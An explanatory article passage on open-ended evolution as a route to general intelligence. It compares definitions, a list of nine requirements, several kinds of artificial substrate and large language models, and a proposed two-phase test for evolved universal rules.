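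Clune also disagrees with Gregor and Besse about the environment. He thinks earlier artificial worlds stalled because their non-living parts never changed. An agent that plays Go against itself won't learn to write poetry, however long it plays. Gregor and Besse expect organisms to change their world enough from within to prevent this.

### What "open-ended" means

Researchers have no agreed definition of open-ended evolution, as *Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks* (2025) points out. The most precise general definition comes from Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*. They imagine an observer who watches a system's products and tries to predict later ones. Let error(t, T) be the observer's expected error in predicting the product at time T after seeing everything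 up to time t. The system is open-ended for that observer if its products are both novel and learnable:

```
novel:      for every t and T > t, some later T' has error(t, T') > error(t, T)
learnable:  for every t < t' < T,  error(t', T) < error(t, T)
```

Under this definition, something harder to predict always comes later (novelty), but more observation always improves prediction (learnability). Sheth and colleagues use the term in the same way. A television showing random noise fails on novelty, because once the observer knows the statistics of the noise there is nothing more to learn. A television that keeps switching between arbitrary, unrelated channels fails on learnability, because past channels don't help to predict the next one.

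The definition of open-endedness depends on the observer and, in practice, on how long they watch. AdA, an agent that Google DeepMind trained on a space of 25 billion task variants, kept acquiring new skills for about a month before progress began to level off, so Hughes and colleagues call it open-ended over that period. They also count AlphaGo as open-ended for human observers during its training, although it can only play Go.

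Hughes and colleagues argue that models trained on a fixed dataset are not open-ended, because an observer who could model the dataset would eventually find nothing new in their output. No person could model the training data of a large language model, and Hughes and colleagues accept that such a model may seem open-ended to people across a broad enough subject. The mathematical results that OpenAI released in 2026 were new to mathematicians, who could also learn from them. These results don't show that the supply of new results is endless, but they make the fixed dataset look like less of a barrier than it did in 2024.

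Hughes and colleagues consider open-endedness essential for superhuman intelligence, but Clune treats open-endedness and general intelligence as separate goals. An algorithm could invent new music forever without becoming intelligent, and another could produce general intelligence and then stop. It is therefore better to treat open-endedness as a possible means to general intelligence than as part of the goal.

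### A combined list

The published lists and the experiments together suggest nine requirements. In the last column, "shown" means experiments support the requirement, usually in small systems, and "argued" means the case for it is still theoretical.

| Requirement | Reason | Test | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed interface for all tasks | Otherwise people solve part of each new task by designing its interface | Fix the interface, then let someone else choose the tasks | Argued |
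| Small changes to a program usually have small effects | Selection needs partial successes to build on | Compare evolutionary search with random guessing | Shown |
| Computing time that adapts to the problem | Harder inputs need more steps | Allow more steps and see whether the system solves harder inputs | Proved for some models |
| Memory that can grow | A fixed memory limits what a system can compute | Set tasks that need more storage than training did | Proved |
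| Learning during a run | A whole lifetime may give evolution only one score, while a learner can use feedback at every step | Stop evolution and give unfamiliar tasks with feedback | Argued |
| Inheritance with variation | Improvements have to survive copying | Check whether offspring keep new abilities | Shown |
| Tasks or niches that act as stepping stones | A hard task gives a beginner no useful signal | Remove the easier tasks | Shown |
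| A cost on resources | Free time and space encourage waste | Vary the cost | Shown for speed, argued for ability |
| Efficient use of available hardware | Search needs an enormous number of trials | Measure the ability gained per unit of computing | Shown for large networks, argued for substrates |

None of the four kinds of system clearly meets the whole list. The ratings below are rough judgements of what researchers have demonstrated, except for entries marked "argued".

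| Requirement | Program soups | Emergent models | Neural cellular automata | Large language models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed interface | partly | partly; a general one only argued for trainable models | partly | yes, for text |
| Small changes, small effects | partly | partly; not in the Game of Life | yes | yes |
| Adaptive computing time | partly | yes, in EM43 | partly | yes, in reasoning models |
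| Growing memory | no | partly; growing programs only argued | partly | partly, with external storage |
| Learning during a run | no | partly; self-improvement only argued | not shown | partly |
| Inheritance with variation | yes | yes, with outside copying | gradients replace it | gradients replace it |
| Stepping stones | yes, if people supply niches | no | no | yes, mostly from people |
| Cost on resources | yes, in the version with tasks | partly | no | partly |
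| Efficient use of hardware | not shown | not shown | yes | yes |

Large language models do best, partly because people supply much of what a substrate would have to develop. Their main weakness on this list is lasting learning. A model can learn from examples in its prompt, but its weights normally stay the same while people use it. External notes help. In *TerraLingua*, agents build on texts that others left, so they can invent new conventions without changing the underlying model.

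EM43, an emergent model, can expand its working memory by lengthening its row when it needs more space. Bocchese and colleagues hope that programs could grow too, which would let a substrate store more facts without a larger update rule. Until someone builds such a substrate, they suggest using large models to store facts and small iterated models to carry out algorithms. Their experiments tested neither idea.

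#### Costs and niches without a score

The case for a resource cost is mixed. In the soup with tasks, it made programs faster but no more successful. Sharma (2026), in *Genesis*, removed the score altogether and made longer genomes more expensive to maintain. Part of the cost was

```
0.005 × (genome length)^1.5
```

so a genome of length 100 cost 5 units and one of length 400 cost 40. In seven of 12 runs, evolution stayed active, meaning that at least a tenth of genetic changes typically lasted more than 500 generations. But complexity levelled off in all seven. A cost that rises faster than length may have contributed to this, so a designer who wants complexity to keep growing has to be careful about how steep the cost is.

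Sharma then let organisms deposit a long-lasting chemical, to see whether changing their surroundings would help. In a control group, organisms used the resources a deposit requires, but no chemical appeared. Behaviour was equally complex in both groups, and Sharma concludes that changing the environment is not enough by itself. But the main measure of complexity was zero in both groups, so these organisms never reached the level at which the earlier ones had stalled. The experiment therefore gives little evidence about how to get past that level.

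#### Requirements that conflict

Some of the nine requirements also conflict. Bocchese and colleagues point out that a fixed number of steps makes it easier to process many inputs in parallel but rules out adaptive computing time.

Memory and halting conflict as well. If a substrate starts a new task from the state in which it finished the last one, that state already passes the halting test, so the new run stops immediately. Bocchese and colleagues add an operation R that prepares the final state for reuse:

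```
next program = R( final state )
```

In a Turing machine, R could return the head to the start of the tape and leave the symbols unchanged. In a cellular automaton, it is harder to separate useful memory from debris. This difficulty ruined the Game of Life controller when the researchers stopped resetting its board.

### Bare physics or elements that learn

The biggest disagreement is about what the elements should be able to do from the start. Bocchese and colleagues are interested in a level below neurons. Living things without nervous systems can behave adaptively, and nervous systems are themselves structures that obey physical laws. If a neural network were the best solution to a task, it could in principle emerge inside a universal substrate. Bocchese and colleagues don't claim to know whether starting below neurons is better than starting with artificial neurons.

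Gregor and Besse start with neural networks because they think starting without them would take too much computation. They want each network to have an evolvable learning rule. They argue that a brain's learning can be approximated by a fairly simple local rule, in which each neuron and connection changes according to nearby activity. A search might find such a rule. They cite AutoML-Zero, which searched through combinations of basic mathematical operations and found some simple neural learning methods. Those methods are still far from a rule that works in any situation.

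Clune takes a position in between. He suggests that designers might supply several types of neuron, separate niches and populations of agents, instead of starting with "nothing but the laws of physics and a soup of atoms". They might then look for the smallest set of ingredients that works. He also worries that a generator that can produce every possible environment may be impossible to search, so it might be better to restrict it to worlds with realistic physics.

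A substrate that provides only bare physics needs little computation per element. In EM43, for example, a cell only looks up one table entry per step. But evolution has to produce a working learner before learning can speed anything up, and the search may get little guidance until then.

Starting with elements that already learn would avoid much of that work, but each element takes more computation to run. Gregor and Besse's networks typically have 16 internal units, and the connections among those units alone require 256 multiplications per step. A full grid of 160,000 networks needs about 41 million per step. The designers' choices also limit what can emerge, and the system would have to compete with large neural networks, which already have an effective training method.

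Building in learning looks like the better choice for someone who mainly wants a capable system, though bare physics makes more sense for studying where intelligence comes from. The experimental evidence is thin, but in the food-and-poison task the recurrent network did better than the substrate after about half as many generations.

More capable elements might also need fewer physical rules in their environment. Gregor and Besse wonder whether good learners would need any artificial chemistry, or whether a simple rule about energy would be enough for them to keep outsmarting one another.

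#### Whether the rules should evolve

A substrate's rules could also evolve. *Evolving Symbiosis, from Barricelli's Legacy to Collective Intelligence* (2026) compares the program soup of Agüera y Arcas and colleagues with the work of Nils Barricelli, a pioneer of artificial life. The soup's programs can rewrite each other, but the interpreter that runs them stays the same. Barricelli's "norms" define the rules of interaction themselves. Sharma suspects that fixed physics prevents open-ended evolution, and is preparing an experiment with 100 worlds that differ in settings such as diffusion and decay. Worlds that sustain more complexity will produce more offspring.

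This adds a second search on top of the first. Each world has to run for a long time before anyone can score it, and if the rules keep changing, programs that worked under the old rules may stop working.

### The two-phase test

In the test that Bocchese and colleagues propose, the interface and halting condition never change, and the rule evolves only in the first phase:

```
phase 1:  evolve one rule f together with programs p1, p2, ..., pn,
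          so that f with program pi solves task i, for every i
phase 2:  freeze f and search only for programs that solve new tasks
```

This would be the first attempt to train a model that has latent universality in practice.

EM43's rule table has 120 free bits, and its usual ten-cell program has 20. Once the rule is frozen, there are only 4^10, or about a million, possible programs, so a computer could try them all. But they can compute at most that many different functions, and most of those are probably useless. With 50 cells there would be about 10^30 programs, far too many to try. Harder tasks will need longer programs, so the test depends on whether phase 1 can produce a rule that makes longer programs easy to find.

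Phase 1 could require a lot of computation. If it has 20 tasks, and a fair trial of a rule takes 100,000 candidate programs per task, testing one rule takes two million runs. Testing a population of 40,000 rules, the size used for EM43, takes 80 billion runs per generation. Evolving the rules and programs together takes less computation, but may discard a promising rule before its programs have had time to improve.

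Another risk is that the rule simply stores the solutions to the phase 1 tasks. A twenty-bit program is more than long enough to act as a label that selects one of them. The phase 2 tasks therefore need to be different in kind. If phase 1 consists of adding and doubling, for example, phase 2 could include sorting a list or checking whether brackets match.

#### What would count as success or failure

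The strongest evidence for the route would be a frozen rule that helps with tasks its designers did not anticipate. Searches using that rule should find programs that stay correct well beyond the training inputs, and should need far fewer trials than searches using a random rule or the Game of Life. Evolutionary search should also clearly beat random guessing. Most encouraging would be if each new task needed fewer trials as phase 1 included more tasks. Substrates would then have something comparable to scaling, where a larger investment produces a more useful general system.

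Comparing the substrate with a small recurrent network on the same tasks, with the same amount of computing, would show whether the substrate has any advantage. Even if the substrate clearly did better, parts of the combined list would remain untested. The result wouldn't address Clune's third pillar, because people would still choose the tasks, and the programs might not learn anything during a run.

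It would count against the route if the frozen rule worked only for close variants of the phase 1 tasks, or if the number of trials needed doubled with every bit added to the program, as in a blind search. A single failure would be weak evidence, because the cause could be a poor interface, too few tasks or a bad search method. Bocchese and colleagues already faced that ambiguity when EM43 failed to multiply. Repeated failures would be much stronger evidence if researchers varied the interface and search method, and if adding tasks and computing power to phase 1 made no difference to phase 2.
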